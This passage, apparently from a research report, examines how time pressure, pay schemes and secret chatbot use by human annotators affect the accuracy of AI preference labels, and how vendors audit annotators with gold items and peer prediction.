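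Three minutes is little time to check facts, but Google's guidelines did not require much checking. They told annotators to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary when judging helpfulness. One sample answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, and the guidelines called the mistake minor. An annotator who missed an error that only a long search would reveal may therefore have followed the guidelines exactly. However, the guidelines also said that answers should not contain inaccurate information, and one of their examples concerned evidence on the right dose of a blood pressure drug. Three minutes seems too short to apply that part properly.

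Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. If so, wrong labels would do less damage than the workers feared, but that doesn't show whether the labels followed the guidelines.

Two years later, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of another Google vendor, GlobalLogic, for The Guardian. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reprinted her report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One annotator had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another said her limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started. Within those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, and the change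 made her doubt the quality of her work. If a task contained two such responses, reading them would take about four minutes, so the cut would have left 11 minutes for everything else instead of 26.

A third annotator, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said managers first told her to put quality before quantity. Within days they were asking why she took so long, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". A supervisor who says this is not only setting a tight deadline but in effect telling the annotator which instructions to ignore.

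Annotators also described judging subjects they didn't understand. One said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew neither subject. GlobalLogic's annotators could once skip such prompts, but in December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. An annotator who adds the note can therefore approve a response with a serious technical error and still follow the guidelines. More time wouldn't help much, since few people could learn the necessary astrophysics in half an hour.

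Bansal also reported that when two GlobalLogic annotators rate the same response differently, they meet to reach a consensus. One worker said that the more domineering of the two bullies the other into changing the rating. If this is common, agreement rates calculated after these meetings don't measure how closely annotators follow the guidelines. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google repeated that the ratings don't directly affect its models and said that they help it measure how well its systems work.

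Business Standard (2025), summarizing a WIRED investigation, reported that specialists doing the same job earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through subcontractors. Google responded that these people worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Google's parent company, Alphabet. GlobalLogic could look for an effect of pay by comparing the two groups' accuracy on the same gold items, but the direct hires may also have had more experience, which could explain a difference.

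Complaining about conditions may also seem risky. More than 200 of Google's AI contractors, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* (2025). Some believed they were let go for complaining about pay and conditions, while others had heard that the project was winding down. Workers who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell a manager that a time limit makes the guidelines impossible to follow.

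### A union survey of US data workers

Interviews with a handful of annotators can't show how common these conditions are. The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, describes the survey, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

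The organizers piloted the questionnaire with union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and the union is campaigning for better conditions, so the percentages may overstate the problems. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included content writers and search raters as well as people who compare chatbot answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that problems exist across several vendors than of how common they are among preference annotators.

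| Topic | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Time targets | 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work |
| Skipped tasks | More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least once in a while because of the targets, and 33% did so frequently every week |
| Standards for staying on the job | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear |
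| Training | 15% called it highly effective, 49% moderately effective, 36% not effective |

When annotators don't have time to follow the guidelines, skipping a task may be the most faithful thing they can do, since it doesn't produce a wrong label. But if they mostly skip long answers, the developer gets few labels on the comparisons that need the most care.

According to the survey's summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, which is an exaggeration. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", and 37% of respondents had answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Still, 46% reported this at least several times a week, which is a lot.

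In the interviews, a worker for the vendor Telus said that if he spends ten minutes on a video with a five-minute limit, he gets paid for five. At the $14 an hour that another Telus worker reported, he would effectively earn $7 an hour on that task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that belongs to the vendor Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired at its maximum time and paid nothing. Under that rule, a worker who is running out of time has a financial incentive to submit any label at all.

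Threatening to remove workers does less to make labels accurate when the standards are unclear. 31% of respondents had been suspended, and workers complained that platforms don't explain suspensions. One said that workers can't improve without knowing why a client rejected their work. Annotators who can see the clock but don't know how their accuracy is judged will reasonably put more effort into speed.

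Some of the problems come from the guidelines themselves. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, a figure nobody measured. A GlobalLogic worker said that annotators had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of responses they saw. When the documents didn't cover a case, annotators could only guess what the reviewer would choose.

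### Outlier, Mercor and other vendors in 2025 and 2026

Workers on these platforms describe different levels of pressure. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) includes several fairly contented Outlier workers. One earned about $35 an hour. Another, who averaged $17 to $20 on most projects, reviewed real chat histories in 30-minute blocks, rated the responses against a rubric, and looked up any claims about science or mathematics. Several compared the work to spot-checking a news story, which suggests that they checked names and figures but not every claim. A Scale AI spokesperson said that the flexible, remote work tends to suit journalists' schedules, but workers had accused the platform of failing to pay for logged hours. The time allowed evidently varies a great deal between projects on the same platform.

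A 2026 article on the news site bianet covers Mercor, Outlier and similar companies. Its main account of time pressure comes from a communications expert identified by the pseudonym Victoria, who worked for an unnamed vendor on a project for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the developer sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost pay on tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

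When tasks are that scarce, an annotator has another reason to hurry, because someone else may take the next task while they finish the current one. Victoria also said that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project seems to have been very different, with office hours and a shared chat room.

The same article describes a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, which pays less but has a reputation for stability and strong team leaders. He said his team and its leaders trusted each other, though the project ended without notice after two years. The hourly rate is only part of an annotator's conditions, but one case can't show that support matters more than money.

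Several vendors have faced lawsuits. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of workers as contractors, according to bianet. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft, and workers sued Mercor over a security breach. These cases concern pay, privacy and employment status, so they aren't evidence about the accuracy of labels.

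### From pressure to wrong labels

Together, the accounts make it very likely that some annotators have too little time to follow their guidelines. Workers at different companies describe similar limits, and Bloomberg saw some of them in writing. But nobody in these accounts compared labels with the correct ones. Although the annotator whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 came to doubt her work, we don't know how much her accuracy fell.

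Adherence to the guidelines might not have fallen at all on some tasks. Judging whether a response is too chatty may take only a minute, and practice makes people faster. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement in their Setswana study, but labeling a tweet's sentiment doesn't require a web search. A short time limit probably does the most harm when the guidelines require annotators to check something.

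### Experiments on pay and quality

Experiments can show whether money changes the quality of work, since researchers can assign pay at random and compare the results with known answers. Mason and Watts ran two on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2009. People who earned more did more work but not better work. Mason and Watts argued that people with higher pay also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others. A "quota" scheme, which pays only after someone completes a bundle of tasks, did produce better work for less money than an equivalent rate per task.

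Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses for quality in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). In their main experiment, 1,000 people looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone could earn a base payment of $0.50, and some could earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that others found. People offered this bonus caught 1.3 more mistakes on average. An unconditional extra $1 had the same effect but cost $1.50 a person, compared with $0.97 for the bonus.

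To explain why unconditional pay helped despite the 2009 results, Ho and colleagues suggest that workers always fear that a client will reject poor work, and that they try harder when they have more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The threat of removal for low scores may motivate preference annotators in a similar way, but only if they believe that accuracy keeps them on the project.

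A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, but people found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Requiring people to find everything the others had found didn't clearly help, perhaps because some gave up.

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks to see where a $1 bonus for quality works.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | Yes |
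| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Reading handwriting | No | Little, but accuracy was already 95.2% |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No, though accuracy was only 75.4% |

The researchers conclude that a bonus helps only when more effort leads to better work. They didn't vary how long people spent, so the link between time and accuracy could partly reflect that conscientious people are both slower and more accurate. But the pattern makes sense, since an extra dollar won't help someone make out a word they can't understand in an unfamiliar accent.

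Preference labeling probably includes both kinds of task. Checking whether a link works or whether 2100 is a leap year takes only effort, so a bonus should help. Judging an answer on astrophysics without knowing any is more like transcribing the accented speech, so the developer needs a different annotator. As a simple test, Ho and colleagues suggest that clients run a small pilot at fixed pay and see whether people who take longer do better. A developer could do this separately for each kind of comparison, using gold items.

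### Paying for agreement

Vendors that pay bonuses for quality have to measure it, and because correct labels are expensive, they may be tempted to pay for agreement with other annotators instead. In another Mechanical Turk experiment, summarized in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes. One of the two best schemes penalized people who disagreed with others. People under that scheme averaged almost half a correct answer more than the group without a special incentive, which averaged 2.08.

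Paying annotators for agreement works if people are most likely to agree on the truth. Two people who read an article carefully will find many of the same spelling mistakes. But two annotators who compare long chatbot answers can also agree by both picking the longer one, so paying for agreement could strengthen that shortcut. Paying for correct labels on gold items would be safer.

### Changing the pay or the time limit mid-project

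A change in pay can also affect quality. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) that the size of a quality bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, effort and quality rose if the bonus went up for the second task and fell if it went down. Ho and colleagues point out that every bonus in that study was much larger than the one-cent base payment, so even the smallest may have been enough to get people's full effort.

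If annotators respond the same way, a vendor that shortens the paid time per task partway through a project could get worse labels than one that set the shorter limit from the start. But the experiment involved two consecutive tasks, and annotators might get used to a lower rate over several weeks.

Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), made the most direct comparison of piece rates with pay for time. They had crowdworkers look for signs of planets in graphs of stars' brightness, and added artificial signals to some graphs so that they knew the right answers. They paid people per graph, per mark or for their time, and kept total pay about the same. Quality and time spent differed significantly between the schemes, and the researchers concluded that a client can trade accuracy for speed by choosing among them.

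Each pay scheme also needed a safeguard against a different kind of abuse. People paid per graph could click through without looking, so each graph stayed up for at least five seconds. People paid per mark could mark everything, so they were limited to eight marks. For people paid for their time, the task ended after three minutes of inactivity. A vendor that pays by the hour could use a similar inactivity limit instead of capping the time per task, to avoid penalizing people who are still working.

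Neither these experiments nor Wen and colleagues' experiment with misleading answers varied the time limit for preference comparisons. To measure its effect, a developer could randomly give annotators three, ten or 30 minutes for the same comparisons under the same guidelines, and pay everyone by the hour without a cap. The comparisons should include some gold items that depend on tone and others that depend on a fact the annotator has to look up. If shorter limits lower accuracy only on the factual items, the vendor can keep the short limit for tone and allow more time for facts.

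## Annotators who use chatbots to do the labeling

An annotator paid by the task can save a lot of time by asking a chatbot which answer is better and submitting its choice. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens on preference projects. The available measurements, from crowdworkers doing other tasks, range from 1% to over 80%.

### Estimates from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize medical abstracts, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. They trained a classifier to distinguish human-written summaries from ChatGPT's, using texts from before ChatGPT existed and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It correctly classified about 99% of texts it hadn't seen.

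They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% probability of being machine-made, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The estimated range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of cutoff. The sampling error is larger, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags human writing, since one that wrongly flagged a fifth of human summaries would still label all five correctly about a third of the time.

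A larger study followed on Prolific a month later. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to 168 workers and estimated chatbot use in three ways. The classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries. Averaging its probabilities, after adjusting them to match its real accuracy, gave 35.2%. Correcting the flagged share for the classifier's known errors gave 35.4%. The standard form of that correction is:

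true share = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

Here f is the share of human texts the classifier wrongly flags, and t is the share of chatbot texts it correctly flags. If f were 2% and t were 90%, for example, a flagged share of 33.3% would become 35.6%.

The three estimates agree partly because they all depend on one classifier, so the copying data are better support than that agreement. The classifier had no information about copying, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and only 9% of the others.

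The researchers then split 720 workers into nine groups to see what would reduce chatbot use. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of use was 27.6%. It fell to about 16% when they asked workers directly not to use a chatbot and made copying harder. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was unreliable. Of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

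### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm the flags, and the Mechanical Turk figure may reflect problems with that platform as much as chatbot use, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. They asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but a fall from four people to none could easily be chance.

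The best measurement so far uses chat records instead of a text classifier. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. An OpenAI model was used to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response in any chat that took place during a submission. By this measure, ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, with no detectable increase over the period.

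| Period | Platform and task | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 28–35% without restrictions |
| Summer 2025 | Prolific, survey | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | 83.7% |
| 2022–2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | 1.0% |

The model that read the chats matched a researcher's judgment on only 88 of 100 submissions. Its mistakes can't change the result much, because only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. A bigger gap is that the researchers couldn't see chats with other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the participants used. But they recruited only regular ChatGPT users, which probably raised the estimate.

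A 1% rate of chatbot use across all studies and a 30% rate on summaries can both be accurate, because summarizing suits chatbots unusually well. The rate for preference labeling could fall anywhere in between. Sehgal and colleagues found that people used ChatGPT more often on submissions that took longer and paid more, and comparing two long answers is slow by Prolific's standards. However, annotators on a long project may be more reluctant to use chatbots because they could lose ongoing work.

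Of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, 52.6% involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which are closer to preference labels than writing is. Although 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If preference projects are similar, many annotators will have used a chatbot occasionally and a few will use one routinely.

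### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

A September 2026 investigation by 404 Media is the main evidence that annotators on preference projects use chatbots to do the labeling. 404 Media obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors working on projects for OpenAI. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said colleagues use it "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught. A contractor who admitted using AI provided what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

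According to one document, reviewers must look for AI use but may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They may not use AI detection tools either, because these are unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of an annotator's work rather than a single clue, and they must not tell annotators what made them suspicious. This secrecy keeps the clues useful but makes it hard for a wrongly accused annotator to respond.

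Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, but did not say what evidence it needs to confirm a case.

The documents and Mercor's statement support the contractors' main claims that the ban exists, that some people break it, and that some of them lose their work. None of this evidence shows what share of annotators break the ban. "Tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 10%, and a count of people caught leaves out those who weren't and includes anyone wrongly accused. The accounts also don't distinguish annotators who let a chatbot choose the better answer from those who only had it write their comments.

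A fourth contractor admitted choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this mattered much with hundreds of others rating responses, but added, in IBTimes Australia's fuller quotation, that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

The doubt is reasonable if such people are rare. Suppose a careful annotator is right on 90% of comparisons between two answers, and an equally skilled saboteur guesses on half of them and deliberately reverses the label on the other half. The saboteur will be right 30% of the time, so if 1% of annotators did this and the rest were careful, average accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89.4%. Sabotage should also be fairly easy to catch, because an honest but careless annotator will seldom score far below 50% on gold items.

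### Why a copied choice is hard to spot

People who look for chatbot use mostly look at writing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses that seemed to come from a chatbot. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44.

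A bare vote for A or B has no writing style that could reveal chatbot use, and speed isn't a dependable sign either. Xu and Malkin found that the people they flagged took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues report that Prolific's detection tool covers only open-ended questions. In their data, researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. The researchers also paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the chats showed that the study had banned AI.

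A developer can compare an annotator's choices with a chatbot's, but each match is only weak evidence of copying. Suppose a careful annotator matches the chatbot 80% of the time and a copier matches it every time. One match then multiplies the odds of copying by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and twenty matches in a row multiply them by about 87. If one annotator in 100 is a copier, those twenty matches raise the probability that this annotator is one from 1% to about 47%, which is too low to justify firing them.

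Chatbots also don't always give the same verdict twice, so a copier's labels may not all match the developer's own run of the chatbot. If they match only 90% of the time, the developer needs about 120 labels on average to reach the same level of suspicion. An honest annotator whose taste resembles the chatbot's will look like a copier no matter how many labels the developer collects.

Requiring written reasons, as Project Lily does, gives reviewers more to examine, but an annotator may use a chatbot to write the reasons and not to choose the label. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of the people flagged for chatbot use passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the main chatbots could answer it correctly. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest inattentively. An AI-written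 justification is therefore a reason to distrust a label, but it doesn't show that a chatbot chose the label.

### Five annotators and one chatbot

Secret chatbot use can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose five annotators label the same pairs of answers, the guidelines determine which answer is better in every pair, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. Some of them secretly copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time. Apart from this copying, the annotators' mistakes are independent.

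If three of the five annotators copy, three of the ten possible pairs consist of two copiers and always agree. The other seven pairs agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the average agreement rate is (3 × 100% + 7 × 68%) / 10, or about 78%.

| Annotators who copy | Average agreement between two annotators | All five agree | Majority label is correct | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
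| None | 68% | 33% | 94% | 0.1% |
| Two | 71% | 41% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Three | 78% | 52% | 80% | 1.5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

When three of the five annotators copy the chatbot's label, agreement rises by ten points, but the accuracy of the majority label falls by 14. The chatbot's label always has the majority, so the result is only as accurate as the chatbot, even though the developer pays for five judgments. Unanimous labels also become more common and less trustworthy.

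A better chatbot doesn't fully solve this. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, individual labels would be right 86% of the time on average, up from 80%, but the majority label would be right only 90% of the time, compared with 94% for five independent annotators. The example exaggerates the loss somewhat, because real annotators share some mistakes even when they work alone, so their majority would be right less than 94% of the time.

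Having annotators use different chatbots would restore only part of their independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. These were exam-style questions. Models may share fewer mistakes when they compare chatbot answers, but nothing suggests that their mistakes would be independent.

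Ordinary attention checks may not reveal the problem. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people failed comprehension checks about as often with a model's suggestions as without them, even though the suggestions changed their labels.

### Scoring annotators against a model's labels

A developer that can't tell which annotators copied from a chatbot can still estimate how much an annotator's labels add to what the chatbot would have said. To do this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict one another's and so doesn't require known correct labels.

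The developer first has a model label the comparisons and sorts them by the model's verdict. Within each group, it calculates:

score = rate of matches on the same comparison − rate of matches on different comparisons

The second term pairs one annotator's label on one comparison with a colleague's label on another. It measures how often the two labels would match just because both annotators tend to give the same label within a group. The final score is the average across groups, weighted by group size.

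This example assumes that A and B are correct equally often overall. In the group where the model prefers A, a copier always answers A, so they match a colleague equally often on the same comparison and on different ones, and the score is zero. Two careful annotators score above zero because they notice the same things that the model missed. Each chooses A in 68% of these cases. They match 68% of the time on the same comparison but only 0.68² + 0.32², or 56%, on different ones, which gives a score of 0.12.

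The table applies this to the example with three copiers and averages each person's results over the other four.

| Measure | Careful annotator | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Peer prediction without the model's labels | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Peer prediction with the model's labels | 0.03 | 0 |

The first two measures rank the copiers higher. Only the last ranks the careful annotators higher, and only slightly, because each of them has only one careful colleague to agree with. The method works less well as copying spreads.

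Zhang and colleagues tested the new method on 10,461 preference comparisons that two experts and two other annotators had each labeled. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. The real annotator scored higher 85% of the time with the new method and 65–70% of the time with four alternatives. With an unfavorable mix of cheaters, the alternatives fell below 50% while the new method stayed near 77%.

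This is good enough to decide whose work to examine, but not whom to dismiss. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the cheaters will also flag about 7% of honest annotators. With 100 cheaters among 1,000 annotators, the developer would flag 50 cheaters and 64 honest annotators.

Real cases may be harder to detect than the simulated ones. The simulated copiers used GPT-4 for every label, whereas many people probably consult a chatbot only now and then. The method also works best when the developer correctly guesses which model people are using. When the guess was wrong, the copied labels often still predicted other people's labels, and so could earn points. The researchers had to treat all the original annotators as honest. If some of them had cheated, the method may be better than the results suggest.

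### Whether a chatbot's label is worse

A chatbot's label can follow the guidelines perfectly. For a project with one fixed standard, a chatbot given the full guidelines might follow them more closely than a hurried person would. In the 2023 Prolific study, the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as machine-made kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, although the machine-made summaries were also more alike.

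Chatbots can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. When six people labeled web documents for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. One reason may be that individual labels are noisy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models' chance-corrected agreement was 0.08 higher with the majority label of three people than with each person separately. But this agreement doesn't show that the models were right, because people and models can share a bias toward long or confident answers.

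The argument also depends on the chatbot having the guidelines. The developer doesn't know which model an annotator used, what the annotator asked it, or whether the annotator gave it the guidelines. If model-made labels are good enough, the developer can generate them itself at much lower cost, with a model and instructions it has tested.

When the developer wants to know what people prefer, a label copied from a chatbot is the wrong data, even if it looks sensible. In 55.1% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found in the Prolific records, ChatGPT supplied an attitude, an evaluation or some other personal response.

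Even under a fixed standard, human labels are useful because they can expose a model's mistakes. Suppose the developer's own model labels 100 comparisons and gets 90 right, and an independent annotator who is right 80% of the time labels them too. The two will disagree on about 26 comparisons, including about eight of the model's ten mistakes, so the developer can find most of the mistakes by rechecking about a quarter of the labels. If the annotator copied the same model's answers, the annotator's labels would be more accurate, at 90% instead of 80%, but there would be no disagreements to recheck and all ten mistakes would stay in the data.

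## How vendors and developers audit adherence

Vendors and developers can check annotators at every stage, from application to removal. The table lists the main checks in the order an annotator encounters them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | People who can't apply the guidelines even when they try | Carelessness that begins after hiring |
| Training tasks with feedback | Misread rules | Shortcuts that people take only when nobody corrects them |
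| Gold items | Random labels, misread rules, some shortcuts | Mistakes in the gold labels, and skills the gold items don't test |
| Overlapping labels | One annotator who differs from the others | Mistakes that most annotators share |
| Written justifications | Answers nobody read, rules cited wrongly | Reasons that someone made up afterwards |
| Reviewer scores | Visible mistakes and weak reasoning | Mistakes the reviewer also makes |
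| Time tracking | Labels entered too fast for anyone to have read the answers | Slow but careless work |
| Removal | People who keep failing the other checks | Anyone the other checks missed |

Several of these checks can miss a bias that most annotators and reviewers share. If most of them favor longer answers, for example, they will agree with one another and write plausible reasons for their choices. The surest way to detect this bias is to include a gold item in which the shorter answer is correct.

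### Entry tests and training tasks

Candidates know they are being tested during an entry test, so it measures their ability rather than how they will do routine work. Passing a strict test, such as GopherCite's requirement of 85% agreement with researchers, is weak evidence of how carefully someone will work three months later.

Training tasks can also change how people label. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which OpenAI trained annotators much as it had for its 2020 summarization project, and employed many of the same people. OpenAI paid them by the hour and gave them fairly extensive introductory materials.

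The earlier project had found that length strongly affected which summaries people preferred, so the new guidelines told annotators to treat a summary's length as its budget. Between a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, they had to choose whichever used its space better. Wu and colleagues report that length then had an insignificant effect on summary quality, presumably meaning quality as the annotators judged it.

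This suggests that a specific rule can weaken a surface cue's influence on experienced, well-supported annotators. But the project also capped the length of summaries, and nobody compared annotators with and without the budget rule.

### Scale AI's hidden gold items

Ziegler and colleagues describe a vendor's quality control in unusual detail. For their 2019 project, Scale AI first taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators, who labeled a large set of texts from the original, untrained model. The items on which several of them agreed became gold items. Scale mixed these into its freelancers' work and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. This estimate also affected how often a freelancer received gold items, presumably so that Scale could more often test those it was unsure about. Scale removed freelancers who did badly.

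The paper doesn't give Scale's formula, but a simple example shows how such an estimate can work. Suppose every annotator is right either 90% or 75% of the time. Each correct gold label multiplies the odds that an annotator is in the 90% group by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Each wrong one multiplies them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, so one mistake cancels out about five correct labels. If the odds start out even, an annotator with eight right and two wrong has a 41% chance of being in the 90% group. After ten more correct labels, the chance is 81%.

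The gold labels mostly recorded what trusted annotators agreed on, so a freelancer could pass by sharing those annotators' habits. Scale sometimes also compared labels with a small number from the researchers. Some annotators seem to have relied on checking whether a summary copied from the post. If the trusted annotators did too, that shortcut would have helped freelancers match the gold labels. Nobody tested whether this happened.

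Items on which several people agree are likely to be easier than average. The actual work was largely comparing similar texts, and even the researchers often disagreed on those comparisons. A freelancer could do well on the gold items and still struggle with most of the job.

The gold items also became easier to recognize as training changed the model's writing. At first they looked exactly like the real items, because the same model had written both. Later, an alert freelancer could have told them apart and worked carefully only on the gold items. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a developer can avoid the problem by making new gold items from each version of the model.

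### How long a gold test has to be

If each gold item is equally hard and an annotator is right with probability a, the chance of getting at least m out of n items right is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k), summed from k = m to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The table compares two tests that both require 80%.

| | 20 items, pass mark 16 | 100 items, pass mark 80 |
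|---|---|---|
| Annotator who is right 75% of the time passes | 41% | 15% |
| Annotator who is right 90% of the time fails | 4% | 0.1% |

Suppose 20 out of 100 annotators are right 75% of the time and the other 80 are right 90% of the time. The short test removes about 15 people, including three or four of the better annotators. About eight of the weaker ones stay, so their share of the workforce falls only from 20% to 10%. The long test reduces that share to about 4%.

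The long test takes time, however. If 5% of an annotator's tasks are gold items, the annotator finishes the short test after 400 tasks and the long one after 2,000. At ten minutes per comparison, the average on WebGPT, 2,000 tasks take more than eight weeks of full-time work. By then the vendor will have collected about 1,900 real labels from someone it may decide to remove. Making a fifth of the tasks gold items would cut the wait to about two weeks, but a fifth of the annotator's pay would buy no new labels.

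Ziegler and colleagues note that gold items and discarded labels can easily cost more than the labels a short training run needs. A vendor can spread this cost over several projects by keeping the annotators it has already found reliable.

Keeping a cumulative record also helps, because a bad day then does much less harm to a good annotator. If a vendor gives three separate 20-item tests and removes anyone who fails one, an annotator with 75% accuracy passes all three about 7% of the time, but one with 90% accuracy fails at least one about 12% of the time. If the vendor scores the same 60 items together and sets the pass mark at 50, the weaker annotator passes about 9% of the time and the better one fails only about 3% of the time.

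### Choosing the gold items

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for gold items. The correct answer should be clear, because a wrong label on a close comparison doesn't show whether the annotator was careless or disagreed. The items should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators treat them the same way. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, since annotators can more easily game a system with only a few.

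One proposed way to find suitable comparisons is to use a reward model and keep those on which it most strongly favors one answer. Experts can then review these candidates and discard poor ones. The selection step was tested on six preference datasets. On most of them, the tenth of the reward model's choices with the highest certainty matched the human labels more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some gold items were ordinary comparisons chosen by this method, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. Annotators who got all the gold items right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger when the gold items were ordinary comparisons.

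The result makes sense because following an instruction to pick the first option requires only reading it, while an ordinary-looking gold item requires the same judgment as the real work. Liu and colleagues also interpret the larger gap as a sign that gold items influence how annotators behave, but it could equally mean that these items are better at identifying people who were already accurate.

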